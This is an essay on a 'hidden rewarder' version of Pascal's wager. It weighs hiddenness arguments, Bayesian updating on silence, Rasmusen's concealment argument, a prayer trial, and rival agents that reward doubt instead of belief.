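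These arguments give an agent a reason to conceal its rewards, but not all of them give it a reason to conceal its existence. Olsen makes this objection to Marilyn McCord Adams, who holds that trust in God requires uncertainty. He says uncertainty about what God will do is enough, since he trusts many people whose existence he is sure of, including his father. He thinks Murray's argument escapes the objection because, for Christians at least, God's existence implies heaven and hell. People have no such beliefs about the hidden rewarder, so it could appear to everyone without mentioning the billion units, and nobody would feel any pressure from them.

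### A secret reward can select people but not motivate them

A reward can change what you do only if you know about it or at least suspect it. An employer might arrange for a stranger to drop a stack of papers in the waiting room, then hire whichever applicant helps to pick them up. The applicants don't know about the test, so the job can't be why any of them helped, but the employer still selects a helpful person. Once applicants find out about the test, they will all help, and the employer will mostly learn who wants the job.

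A hidden agent that wants to test people's faith is in the employer's position. If nobody has heard of the reward, the agent can find out who believes without that incentive. But then the reward has no effect on anyone's belief, and nobody can make the wager. Your friend's story tells you about the reward, which gives you a motive to believe and makes your belief worse evidence of whatever the agent was testing for.

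It is also unclear why this agent would need a test. Employers test job applicants because character is hard to see. An agent that can tell sincere belief from pretence can already see into people's minds, and might be able to read their character directly.

Hick's motive avoids this difficulty, because his God hides to improve people rather than to find out about them. However, a secret reward adds nothing to the improvement, because people would become virtuous by making choices in an ambiguous world, and they would make the same choices without it. A generous agent might still want to reward good people afterwards, but it would then have no obvious reason to exclude those who didn't believe in it.

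The wish to avoid coercion fits a completely secret reward, because that puts no pressure on anybody. It fits much less well with a reward that people have heard of and are supposed to weigh by its expected utility. Suppose an open offer of a billion units would be coercive. If the agent hides and so lowers your credence in the reward to one in a million, the expected reward is still a thousand times the cost. If premise 5 is true, you can't reasonably refuse, and having no other reasonable choice is central to Murray's account of coercion.

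Hiding would protect people's freedom only if small chances of huge rewards had little influence on them. An agent that hides for Murray's reason would therefore have to either expect most people to ignore premise 5 or offer them a much smaller reward.

An agent could still use a reward to produce belief without evidence if it let people hear about the reward but gave them no proof. The hidden-rewarder argument depends on such an agent. The agent would want believers, as Brams's God does, and would accept people who believed for the reward. It could not be testing for disinterested faith or trying to keep self-interest out of people's choices, so most of the motives above would not explain why it hides.

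This should reduce your credence in the hidden rewarder, though perhaps not by enough to defeat the argument. The earlier estimate of one in a million was based on one in ten perfectly hidden agents rewarding belief without evidence. If you now think only one in a thousand would, your credence falls to one in a hundred million. The expected reward is then 10 units, which is still more than what you would give up by believing.

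### What belief without evidence would select for

If the reward serves only to select people, an agent that rewarded belief itself would equally reward everyone who believes without evidence, whatever their reasons. Some of them might be trusting, or open to something beyond what they can see, as a defender might say. Others believe because they are gullible, because the belief is comforting, or because everyone around them holds it.

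Whether a person believes in God may depend heavily on where they were born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* reports Stephen Maitzen's comparison of Saudi Arabia, where at least 95% of people believe in a personal God, with Thailand, where at most 5% do. Maitzen doubts that the attitudes people cite to explain non-belief could be so many times more common in one country than in another. An agent that rewarded this belief would be selecting largely for upbringing. Religious belief is an imperfect comparison, since many religious people think they have good evidence and so wouldn't qualify for a reward for believing without it.

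Max Baker-Hytch replied to Maitzen that God may want people to depend on one another for knowledge, in which case belief would cluster by place. That might explain why a God would allow the clustering, but it wouldn't make belief a better guide to anyone's character, because people would still mostly believe what their neighbours had taught them.

However trusting they were, many people would also fail the test because they couldn't believe in a hidden rewarder they had never heard of. Jason Marsh points out that for much of human history, people had no concept of anything like the God of modern monotheism. Lovering makes a similar objection to Murray, arguing that because God hides, some people conclude through no fault of their own that nothing is right or wrong, and so lose the chance to develop moral character that hiding was supposed to protect.

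If the agent wanted courage or kindness, it would do better to watch how people behave. Cullison's hero, who dies for a stranger while thinking that death is probably the end, shows more courage than someone who expects a reward of a billion units. Rewarding only believers would exclude many such people, as well as those who are careful to believe only what their evidence supports, which a different agent might value highly.

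The people this argument persuades may have the weakest claim to the reward. Peter van Inwagen holds that God cares why people believe in him, and a lecture from Biblical eLearning gives his example of constant divine messages in the sky, which would make people believe without changing them. Other philosophers suggest that God might hide from some people so that they don't accept him merely for their own benefit. If you believed in the hidden rewarder because of the expected utility calculation, you would be accepting it for your own benefit. An agent that cared about motives could recognise this and give you no reward, and you would have given up your 1 unit even though the agent existed.

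## What silence shows when an agent may be hiding

People who look for signs of a powerful agent and find none usually don't know whether such an agent would hide. They give some credence to agents that would probably have left a trace and some to agents that never would. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a perfectly hidden agent even if silence is strong evidence that there is no agent of either kind.

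### Updating on silence

Suppose you give a credence of 9% to an agent that would leave traces 99% of the time, 1% to an agent that never leaves traces, and 90% to there being no agent. You search and find nothing. To update these credences with Bayes' theorem, you multiply each one by the probability of finding nothing if that hypothesis is true, then divide each product by the sum of the three products, which is 0.9109.

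| | Prior | Probability of finding nothing | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that leaves traces | 9% | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |
| Perfectly hidden agent | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| No agent | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 98.8% |

Your credence that there is an agent of either kind has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%. Your credence in the perfectly hidden agent has risen from 1% to about 1.1%, but only because your credence in the agent that leaves traces has fallen almost to zero and the total must still be 100%. The hidden agent is still 90 times less probable than no agent, as it was before the search. However many more searches fail, your credence in it can't rise above one in 91, which is also about 1.1%.

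An unsuccessful search makes it much less likely that an agent exists, but more likely that any agent that does exist is hidden. If there is an agent, the chance that it is hidden rises from 10% before the search to about 92% afterwards, which is why someone who already believed in an agent might decide that it must be hiding. But if they transferred all of their original 10% credence in an agent to a hidden one, they would overestimate its probability about ninefold. The hidden version had only a tenth of that credence to begin with, so believing only in that version means giving up the other nine tenths.

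A failed search has only a small effect on the wager. If your credence in the hidden rewarder is one in a million and your other credences are roughly those in the table, the failed search raises the expected reward in the basic sum from 1,000 units to about 1,098.

Premise 2 protects only agents that hide perfectly. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected in each search would have about a 37% chance of escaping a thousand independent searches, and less than a 1% chance of escaping five thousand. A long enough silence is strong evidence against such an agent.

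### The rule on expected evidence

Before you look at a piece of evidence, your credence should equal the average of the credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. If *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is the evidence, then:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* if *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* if not *E*)

In the example, you had an 8.9% chance of finding a trace, which would have made you certain that there was an agent, assuming nothing else could have left it. You had a 91.1% chance of finding nothing, which would lower your credence to about 1.2%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is (0.0891 × 1) + (0.9109 × 0.012), or 10%, which was your starting credence.

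Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays are on Read the Sequences, points out that your credence before looking for a trace must lie between your credence if you find one and your credence if you don't. So if finding a trace would raise your credence, failing to find one must lower it. A trace would lower your credence in the perfectly hidden agent from 1% to 0, because that agent never leaves any.

A believer who dismisses years of silence because the agent hides cannot consistently take a strange dream as a sign from that agent. If the agent sends dreams, every night without one is some evidence against its existence, and if it never sends anything, the dream came from somewhere else.

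The two changes needn't be the same size. If an agent would send dreams only very rarely, a night without one would be extremely weak evidence against its existence. The philosopher Elliott Sober similarly argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false taken literally. He suggests a charitable reading, that absence of evidence is usually not very much evidence of absence.

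Sober also warns against describing the evidence in less detail than we have. Finding fossils intermediate between two species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, so not finding any favours separate ancestry. But a palaeontologist who finds other fossils should also consider what those fossils are, and they may or may not favour separate ancestry. Similarly, people looking for a hidden agent should consider what they have found as well as what they haven't, including any ordinary explanations for events they once attributed to it.

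### The concealment argument

In *The Concealment Argument*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (2015) argues that nobody will ever prove that God exists, whether or not he does. By "God" he means the traditional Christian God, who performs miracles and answers prayers. By "prove" he means persuading the vast majority of open-minded people of average intelligence. Rasmusen assumes that God hides, whereas Brams's game was partly about why he might.

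The argument has two branches. Suppose first that God exists:

- Premise 1a: God exists.
- Premise 2: God is powerful.
- Premise 3: God doesn't want to be provable.
- Conclusion A: Every attempt to prove his existence will fail.

Now suppose that he doesn't:

- Premise 1b: God does not exist.
- Premise 4: Nobody can prove something false.
- Conclusion B: Every attempt to prove his existence will fail.

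Either premise 1a or premise 1b must be true, so every attempt will fail.

God doesn't have to be all-powerful for this to work, only powerful enough to evade human investigators. Rasmusen bases premise 3 on the Bible and on Pascal, and he thinks it sets the Christian God apart, since most gods would want to be provable to receive more worship and sacrifices. Rasmusen allows that God may reveal himself to particular people, as long as they can't convince everyone else.

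The argument also applies to any other powerful being that wants to stay hidden. Rasmusen takes the example of leprechauns from Peter Siegelman. Leprechauns are small and clever enough to avoid most people, and they have a reason to hide, because people who knew about them would pester them for their pots of gold. So we would have no proof of leprechauns even if they existed.

Rasmusen writes that we can imagine many powerful beings that want to stay hidden, "but without evidence it is not rational to believe in them." Concealment explains why there is no point in waiting for proof of God, but any reason to believe in him must come from elsewhere. Rasmusen adds that nothing is at stake with leprechauns, since you couldn't get their gold even if you decided they were real. Something is at stake with the hidden rewarder, which is like a leprechaun that gives its gold to believers, but Rasmusen's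 point about evidence still applies.

A story at the end of his paper shows where a reason to believe might come from. A father named Eli tells his three-year-old son that he will be watching him secretly, then leaves the room. The boy takes a cookie and nothing happens. He calls out and gets no answer. No test he can think of will settle whether his father is watching, but he has good reason to take the possibility seriously because his father told him in person. We have no such reason to take the hidden rewarder seriously, because it has never told anyone anything.

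We are as likely to find no proof if a concealing God exists as if no God exists, so finding none doesn't change the odds between them. It does lower the probability of gods who would have let us find them. Rasmusen accepts that his argument doesn't cover a god who wants as many worshippers as possible. It also doesn't cover one who created the world and then abandoned it, since that god wouldn't bother to hide the evidence. Someone who began with some credence in all these gods should now be less confident that any god exists, for the same reason that the 10% in the example fell to 1.2%.

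### The disproving proof paradox

Rasmusen admits that premise 4 is open to question, because he defines proof as persuasion and a faulty argument might persuade almost everyone of something false. He therefore offers a version without that premise. Suppose someone produces an argument that persuades nearly everybody that God exists. If God existed, he would have prevented this, because he is powerful and doesn't want to be provable. It follows that God does not exist and the argument contains a mistake. Rasmusen calls this the "disproving proof paradox".

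The paradox is an extreme case of the rule on expected evidence. In the example, finding a trace would reduce your credence in the perfectly hidden agent to 0 but make you certain that there was an agent of the other kind. Likewise, a very good proof of God's existence would be a reason to doubt premise 3 before premise 1a. It would rule out a God who never allows such proofs, but it could leave you more confident in one who does allow them.

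### A trial of prayer

Rasmusen predicts that studies of prayer will find no convincing effect even if God answers prayers. God could ignore the prayers for patients in a study, or heal more people in the comparison group, while answering every other prayer in the world. Using old medical records wouldn't solve this problem, because God would have foreseen that researchers would check them.

Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006), in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, tested whether patients recover better when other people pray for them. They randomly assigned 1,802 patients awaiting heart bypass surgery at six American hospitals to three groups. Members of three Christian communities, who knew each patient only by first name and last initial, prayed for patients in two of the groups for 14 days, starting the night before surgery. The nurses who checked the medical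 records for complications within 30 days of surgery didn't know which group each patient was in.

| What researchers told the patients | Did the study's volunteers pray for them? | Patients | Had a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may or may not pray for you | Yes | 604 | 52% |
| People may or may not pray for you | No | 597 | 51% |
| People will pray for you | Yes | 601 | 59% |

Among patients who didn't know whether they were receiving prayers, the complication rate with prayer was 1.02 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 1.15, so the data are compatible with anything from a small benefit to a modest harm. Patients who knew they were being prayed for did worse than those who were prayed for without knowing it. Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation for this and said it might be due to chance.

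The trial would be hard to interpret even if no agent were hiding. In each group, at least 95% of patients expected friends, relatives or members of their religious institution to pray for them, so the trial tested only whether additional prayers from strangers help. The researchers said it could not show whether God exists or answers prayers.

The result of the prayer trial by Benson and colleagues is still strong evidence against some hypotheses. They designed the trial to detect a fall in complications from 50% to 40%. By a rough calculation from their figures, the result is more than a thousand times as probable if the strangers' prayers did nothing as if they reduced the complication rate by ten percentage points. The trial therefore makes it much less probable that there is a God who openly answers such prayers often enough to produce that reduction.

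A God who answers prayers only when nobody is measuring would produce the same result as no God, so the trial doesn't change the odds between those two. Benson and colleagues report that, of four earlier trials with heart patients, two found a benefit from prayer and two found no effect. Anyone who says God makes sure that trials find nothing can't also credit him with the two positive results. Rasmusen is consistent about this. He expects positive results to be inconclusive and suggests that they may appear because journals prefer to publish them.

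Rasmusen explains other gaps in the evidence in the same way. The Gospels describe three hours of darkness at the crucifixion, which no surviving Roman or Jewish history of the period mentions. He suggests that God didn't want such records to survive. By the same reasoning, God can't protect only Christians from hurricanes, because a storm that spared their houses and nobody else's would reveal him. These explanations can stop the missing evidence from counting against a concealing God, but they can't make it evidence for him, because we would expect the same gaps if there were no God.

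### Would a loving God stay hidden?

If we know something about an agent's character, we may be able to say how likely it is to be silent. Schellenberg's argument against God's existence, which the previous section mentioned briefly, depends on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the steps of its latest version roughly as follows:

1. If God exists, he loves every person perfectly.
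2. If God loves people perfectly, he is always open to a relationship with anyone capable of one.
3. If God is always open to such relationships, everyone who is capable of one and isn't resisting it believes that he exists.
4. Some people who are capable of a relationship with God and aren't resisting it don't believe that he exists.
5. Therefore, God does not exist.

Schellenberg defends step 3 by pointing out that you can't knowingly have a relationship with someone unless you believe they exist. He also holds that nobody can form a belief just by trying. If God leaves a willing person without belief, that person can't begin a relationship with him, however much they want one. People can shut God out themselves, for example by deliberately avoiding evidence. Schellenberg says the divine light would stay on "unless we close our eyes".

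For step 4, he cites people who have searched honestly and remained unconvinced, and people who have lost their faith and would love to have it back. He also cites whole societies that had no concept of a personal God, including prehistoric hunter-gatherers. It is hard to believe that all of these people were resisting God.

The main reply is that a loving God might have good reasons for leaving some willing people without belief, at least for a time. The motives discussed in the previous section are proposals for what those reasons are. But some critics don't think they need to identify one, because God's reasons could easily be beyond human understanding. On this view, our failure to think of a good reason doesn't show there isn't one. Rasmusen gives the example of a toddler whose parents let a man in a white coat stick needles into him. The child can't understand why loving parents would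 allow this, but they have a good reason.

The example also suggests an answer to the reply, since the toddler can see his parents, and they can comfort him even if they can't explain the injection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument about suffering, that a God whose reasons we couldn't grasp would at least assure us that he had some. Many people who suffer have received no such assurance. A defender could say that God also has an unknown reason for withholding it, but each added unknown reason makes it harder to say what we should expect a loving God to do.

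If Schellenberg's first three steps are right, the probability that a willing person would lack belief is 0 if God exists, so even one such person disproves God's existence. If God's reasons are beyond us, we don't know that probability. The disproof then fails, but we also can't say that unbelief is equally likely whether or not God exists.

If we can't tell why an agent hides, we have little basis for knowing what it would reward. This weakens another possible defense of the hidden rewarder, that its reasons for hiding are beyond us.

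### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theorists also believe in agents who hide the evidence of what they do. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999) asks us to imagine that neutrinos, which are already very hard to detect, "actively sought to avoid detection". People investigating a real conspiracy face this problem, unlike physicists studying neutrinos.

Keeley doesn't think the main fault of bad conspiracy theories is that nobody can prove them false. Richard Nixon really did obstruct the investigation of the Watergate break-in. Investigators might never have discovered this if they had given up on the theory when their early attempts to confirm it failed.

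Keeley objects instead that the longer a conspiracy theory goes without good evidence, the more people and institutions its believers have to distrust. His main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Some people claimed that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had known about the plot, failed to stop it and then covered up their failure. At first, this required only a few agents and their superiors to keep a secret. When the FBI investigated and reported no such cover-up, believers had to suppose that the FBI was involved too, and then that journalists were. Keeley argues that someone who continues in this way eventually has no grounds left for believing anything.

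Adding conspirators also makes continued silence less likely. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. Ten people then have about a 60% chance of keeping it, and a hundred have about a 0.6% chance. The true rate is disputed. Kurtis Hagen examines several arguments that conspiracies tend to fail, including Keeley's, and finds them unconvincing.

Keeley goes too far when he writes that a lack of evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" theories about agents who hide. If there is no conspiracy, investigators will almost certainly find no evidence of one, so they can't be much more likely to find nothing if there is a conspiracy, however good the conspirators are at hiding. Finding nothing can make competent conspirators more probable relative to careless ones, but it gives almost no support to the claim that there were any conspirators.

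People can protect almost any claim by adding someone who hides the evidence. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* gives the example of the flat Earth. Photographs from space count against a flat Earth, but they might not count against a flat Earth with conspirators who fake them. But the claim with conspirators can't be more probable than a flat Earth was to begin with, just as added details can't make the hidden rewarder more probable.

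The hidden rewarder avoids some of these problems. It acts alone, so it has no accomplices who could reveal the secret. It does nothing until it gives the reward, so it has nothing to cover up. Believing in it also doesn't require you to distrust the FBI or medical researchers. An agent that intervenes in the world and then removes the evidence is more like a conspiracy. If God alters the results of prayer trials, he might alter other evidence too. Rasmusen recognises this danger and suggests adding the premise that God wouldn't plant false evidence strong enough to mislead all open-minded people.

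An agent that does nothing observable is harder to argue against, but it is also impossible to tell apart from any other agent that does nothing observable. Another such agent might reward people for refusing to believe without evidence. Silence would be equally probable from both agents, so no amount of it could make one more likely than the other.

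## Rival agents that reward the opposite

Premise 3 is that no rival agent offsets the hidden rewarder's reward. Pascal made the same assumption about God, and the many-gods objection is that his table therefore leaves out some of the payoffs.

### The many-gods objection

In 1746, Denis Diderot remarked of Pascal's wager, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan develops the remark into a table with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam then both have infinite expected utility, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other. It still favors either religion over believing in neither god, which has only finite expected utility.

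If there might also be a generous god who saves everyone, unbelief has infinite expected utility too. A defender of the wager can still say that unbelief is riskier, because a Christian gains if either the Christian god or the generous one exists, while an unbeliever gains only if the generous one does.

Rivals of this kind don't defeat the hidden-rewarder argument either. Suppose there might be a thousand hidden agents, each of which would give its own believers a billion units of utility, and your credence in each is one in a million. Many religions forbid the worship of other gods, but nothing in your friend's story forbids belief in other hidden agents. If each belief lowers your utility by 1 unit, you should adopt all thousand under the expected utility rule. You may suspect from this that the argument is flawed, but it gives you no reason to withhold belief.

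The philosopher J. L. Mackie extended Diderot's point in 1982. He wrote that the one church offering salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin, and that God might already have chosen whom to save, whatever they do. James Cargile had shown in 1966 how easily anyone can invent more gods. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, for every real number there could be a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, imagines gods who save only people who wear purple slippers indoors, each requiring a slightly different shade.

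Examples like these cause a different problem when the reward is finite. If only one of the possible agents can exist, the more of them you take seriously, the less credence each can have. Suppose you divide your one-in-a-million credence in the hidden rewarder equally among a million versions of it, each of which rewards only people who believe in that exact version. Your credence in each is then one in a trillion, and the expected reward for believing in any one of them is 0.001 units, far less than the cost. A defender has to either stay vague about what people must believe or explain why one version deserves most of the credence.

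### A god who favours doubters

The most important rival is the opposite rewarder, an equally hidden agent that rewards people for withholding belief when they lack evidence. The idea is older than its use against Pascal. In his *Dialogues*, David Hume suggested that if God took offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would be "entitled to his compassion and indulgence", because they suspend judgement on such matters. Duncan reports that Leslie Stephen was apparently the first to use such a god against the wager, in 1898. Mackie and several later philosophers did the same.

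The narrator of a short story by Roth, in *Roko's Wager*, argues that even if the Christian God is the only possible god, he might be testing people's intelligence and might punish those who professed faith in him on too little evidence.

You don't have to believe in an opposite rewarder to receive its reward, and believing in it without evidence would disqualify you. It affects the calculation as long as you give it positive credence, and regularity, the usual defence of premise 1, also applies to it.

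Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, worked out an argument of this sort in detail. He imagined a "Perverse Master" who gives infinite bliss to people who believe in no supernatural being and infinite torment to everyone else, including people who believe in the Perverse Master. Martin also assumed that God punishes unbelievers with infinite torment, which gives these payoffs:

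| | God exists | Perverse Master exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | Infinite reward | Infinite punishment | Small loss |
| Believe in the Perverse Master | Infinite punishment | Infinite punishment | Small loss |
| Believe in neither | Infinite punishment | Infinite reward | Small gain |

Believing in the Perverse Master is the worst choice because it brings torment from both beings. For each of the other two choices, Martin lets the infinite reward and infinite punishment cancel out. The decision then depends only on the last column, where believing in neither has the better outcome.

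A believer could add another being that makes belief advantageous again. Martin replies that the unbeliever can always add one in response, and that in the long run all the values cancel except those in the column where no such being exists. He also describes the exchange as a contest that a person loses by admitting that the opponent's latest being has some chance of existing.

Infinity minus infinity is undefined rather than zero, so Martin's infinite payoffs don't cancel. A finite reward and a finite punishment can cancel, but only if size multiplied by probability is the same for both. A reward of a billion units with a one-in-a-million chance does not cancel a punishment of the same size with a one-in-ten-million chance. Martin says in a footnote that his argument needs only a slight modification to deal with finite rewards, but he doesn't supply it.

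People use the name "atheist's wager" both for arguments like Martin's and for an argument about conduct. The second argument holds that a benevolent god would reward a good life whether or not the person believed, and that if there is no god, a good life still leaves the world better off. It concludes that people should live well and need not worry about belief. Because this god treats believers and unbelievers alike, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of believing and not believing and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it is not an opposite rewarder.

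### How much more probable the hidden rewarder must be

To add the opposite rewarder to the basic sum, let *p* be your credence in the hidden rewarder and *q* your credence in the opposite rewarder. Assume that each would give a reward of *V*, that believing lowers your utility by *c*, and that at most one of the two exists.

| | Hidden rewarder (*p*) | Opposite rewarder (*q*) | Neither (1 − *p* − *q*) |
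|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | *V* − *c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| Withhold belief | 0 | *V* | 0 |

Believing has an expected utility of *pV* − *c*, and withholding belief has an expected utility of *qV*. Believing is therefore better only if *pV* − *c* is greater than *qV*, which we can rearrange as:

*p* − *q* > *c* / *V*

Duncan derives the same kind of condition for Christianity and unbelief, using a very large finite number for the value of heaven.

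With a reward of 10⁹ units and a cost of 1 unit, *p* must exceed *q* by more than one in a billion. If *p* is one in a million, these are the results for different values of *q*:

| Credence in the opposite rewarder (*q*) | Expected utility of withholding belief | Net gain from believing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 999 |
| 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 900 | 99 |
| 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ | 999 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | −1 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,100 | −101 |

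If the hidden rewarder and the opposite rewarder are equally probable, their rewards cancel and believing loses you one unit. But the hidden rewarder needs to be only slightly more probable for you to gain by believing. When the opposite rewarder is 10% less probable, you gain 99 units on balance.

Pointing out that an opposite rewarder is possible is therefore not enough. Duncan calls this the "ambitious" many-gods objection and rejects it. In *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Graham Oppy claims more carefully that atheists and agnostics typically think they have no more reason, or hardly any more, to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternatives. But "hardly any more" reason could be enough for the wager to succeed. If the reward is 10¹⁵ units and the cost is still 1, the hidden rewarder needs to be more probable than its rival by only about one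 part in a billion.

The same sensitivity works against the defender, because withholding belief is better if the opposite rewarder is even slightly more probable than the agent that rewards belief. To recommend belief in the basic case, you would have to know that the opposite rewarder is at least 0.1% less probable, though nobody has observed either agent. If you can only place each credence between one in a billion and one in a million, the net gain from believing could be anything from −1,000 to 998 units.

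The sum also depends on the assumption that the rewards are equal. An opposite rewarder a thousand times less probable than the hidden rewarder would still cancel it by offering a thousand times as much, and whoever invents the story can choose any number. Duncan reports Alan Hájek's worry that finite rewards would lead rival religions to outbid one another. Duncan answers that his large number only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, so no religion can gain by naming a larger one. This reply doesn't apply to the hidden rewarder, because its reward is an actual finite amount.

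The other assumption is that belief has a disadvantage. Martin considers the objection that even a false belief might comfort people in a crisis. He replies that unbelievers take responsibility for their problems and avoid a false belief, while the comfort of a false hope is unlikely to last. If he were wrong, *c* would be negative and a tie would favour belief. The hidden rewarder's story is simpler because it includes a small disadvantage by stipulation.

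### Attempts to break the tie

Defenders of Pascal have offered several reasons to think that his God is more probable than the alternatives, or to leave them out of the decision table. A reason that supports belief in a god with a long religious history may not support belief in a newly invented agent.

#### Choosing the more probable god

George Schlesinger proposed that when several choices have infinite expected utility, you should take the one most likely to bring the reward. Jackson and Rogers likewise prefer a 0.9 chance of salvation to a 0.1 chance.

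Schlesinger's rule is sensible, but it isn't needed for the hidden rewarder, because the expected utility rule already favours the more probable agent when the reward is finite. Both rules still require a separate judgement about which agent is more probable.

#### Tradition

Jeff Jordan argues that we may ignore invented gods because they lack "the backing of a living tradition". Generations of people as capable as we are have examined the traditional religions, and he thinks this gives those religions some weight that a god of purple slippers doesn't have.

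Pasternack replies that earlier thinkers may have been as intelligent as we are but lacked our knowledge. Traditions preserved many false claims for centuries, such as the belief that demons cause disease, so a claim's long survival is weak evidence that it is true. He adds that an appeal to religious tradition is unlikely to move the atheists and agnostics the wager is supposed to persuade.

Even if Jordan is right about Christianity, his argument excludes the hidden rewarder along with its opposite. Several religions praise faith, but they also claim revelations, prophecies or miracles, so they are not traditions about an agent that has never given anyone a sign.

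#### The options people take seriously

Franklin's defence is that a real decision-maker may leave out gods whom philosophers have merely imagined. This applies to the proposed god as well as to its rivals. He compares the defence to the standard of proof in criminal trials, where a court can convict someone even though a fanciful story in which they are innocent remains possible. He says the worldly Parisians whom Pascal addressed took only Catholicism and atheism seriously.

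Paul Saka answers that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, Greek and Roman paganism, the religions of the Americas and several kinds of Protestantism, and that they could easily have imagined more. Franklin himself concedes that Pascal did not state the options fairly. Pascal belonged to the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, and their Jesuit opponents thought good works might be enough for salvation. If the Jesuits were right, someone could wager against God and still be saved.

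Franklin's standard rules out both the hidden rewarder and the opposite rewarder. This holds even though your friend's story has made you consider the hidden rewarder and nobody has mentioned the opposite one, because your friend could have told you the opposite story just as easily. People who want followers have a motive to describe agents that reward belief, and fewer people have a motive to describe agents that reward doubt, so we should expect to hear more stories of the first kind even if the two agents are equally probable.

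#### Simplicity

Lycan and Schlesinger borrow from science the principle that we should prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. They argue that an "absolutely perfect" God is the simplest of the possible gods, because his perfection implies all his other traditional qualities. A god who loves a particular number raises further questions, and answering them complicates the theory. In *Betting on God* (1999), Armour-Garb argues that simplicity won't rescue the wager.

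A hidden agent that rewards belief without evidence is no simpler than one that rewards withholding belief, whatever we decide about Pascal's God. Both are powerful agents that hide, and their descriptions differ only in which response to missing evidence they reward. Nor is it clear that a perfect agent would reward belief without evidence. If perfection implies anything here, it may be that the agent would reward good reasoning.

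#### Repeated deliberation

Paul Bartha treats the wager as a series of decisions. After each one, your credence in a god changes in proportion to how good a choice that god seemed, roughly as natural selection changes how common a trait is. He argues that a set of credences is acceptable only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that further deliberation would leave it unchanged. Some of these equilibria favour a god like Pascal's.

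A simplified version shows how this could affect our two agents. Suppose that in each round you multiply your credence in each agent by the expected reward for doing what it wants, and then rescale the results. If your credences start in the ratio 10 to 9, the ratio is 100 to 81 after one round and 10,000 to 6,561 after two. If they start out equal, they stay equal. The process can therefore magnify a small lead for either the hidden rewarder or the opposite rewarder, but it can't create one.

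#### Gods that a gambler can't choose

Pasternack tries to exclude gods using only the assumptions a person must make to wager at all. These assumptions rule out a trickster god who ignores his own promises, because nobody can predict what choosing him would bring. They also rule out a god who forbids wagering, since anyone who chose that god by wagering would already have broken the rule.

This doesn't remove the opposite rewarder. It keeps its promises, and it doesn't mind if you calculate expected utilities, as long as you don't end up believing without evidence. Someone who withholds belief also isn't choosing the opposite rewarder in Pasternack's sense, since they only give it some credence.

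Pasternack argues against the purple-slippers god using Immanuel Kant's view that practical reasoning presupposes a just universe, in which people are eventually as happy as they deserve to be. A god who gave eternal joy to cruel people because they wore the right slippers would violate this. But an agent that gave a billion units to cruel believers and nothing to kind doubters would violate it too, so a defender of the hidden rewarder can't safely use the argument.

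### Which agent is more likely to hide?

Silence isn't evidence for either agent over the other but, as with Pascal's "equal risk", that doesn't make them equally probable. Comparing their probabilities requires asking what sort of powerful agent might exist and how it would probably behave.

Duncan considers this question for morally perfect gods. He thinks it is arbitrary, and so immoral, for a god to save some people and not others because of innocent beliefs. Philip Quinn had defended such a god by arguing that nobody deserves an infinite reward, so salvation is a gift and God can give it to whomever he likes. Duncan replies with the example of a teacher who gives out sweets that none of her pupils have earned but leaves out the one child with red hair. She treats that child wrongly even though the sweets are a gift.

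This counts against both the Christian-favouring god and the one who favours sceptics, but Duncan thinks it counts less against the second. If the evidence for God is insufficient, people who withhold belief are reasoning well, so a god who rewards them is at least rewarding a virtue. Duncan sets this moral advantage against the very weak support he thinks scripture gives the Christian god. He concludes that nobody can weigh such small probabilities precisely enough to say which god is more likely, so the wager doesn't favour either choice.

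A Christian can dispute this by claiming there is plenty of evidence for God. Duncan quotes William Lane Craig, who says that people reject Christ because they want nothing to do with God, never for lack of evidence. Duncan finds this unfair to unbelievers, and notes that someone who thinks the evidence is sufficient doesn't need the wager. Nobody could make Craig's charge on behalf of the hidden rewarder, because in that story there is no evidence to ignore.

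No scripture supports the hidden rewarder, so there is none to weigh against the moral argument. Duncan's reasoning makes the opposite rewarder somewhat more probable if we assume that powerful agents are good, but gives neither agent an advantage if we assume that they may be morally flawed. Comparison with agents we know is inconclusive, because good teachers reward careful reasoning but many rulers reward their subjects for loyalty they have been given no reason to feel.

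The agents' reasons for hiding may more clearly favour the agent that rewards withholding belief. An agent that wants people to believe in it, as God does in Brams's original game, loses most of its potential believers by hiding. An agent that wants to see whether people will withhold belief when they have no evidence must hide. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a powerful agent of each kind exists, and that an agent that wants belief has a 1% chance of hiding perfectly, compared with 2% for one that wants restraint. Then *p* is one in a million and *q* is two in a million, and believing leaves you 1,001 units worse off on average.

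We shouldn't put much trust in these numbers. An agent that can read minds would have little need to test people's reasoning or their faith. But the defender has to show that *p* is greater than *q*, and the considerations that don't depend on evidence from the agents themselves seem, if anything, to suggest that *q* is greater.

### Betting on a secular life

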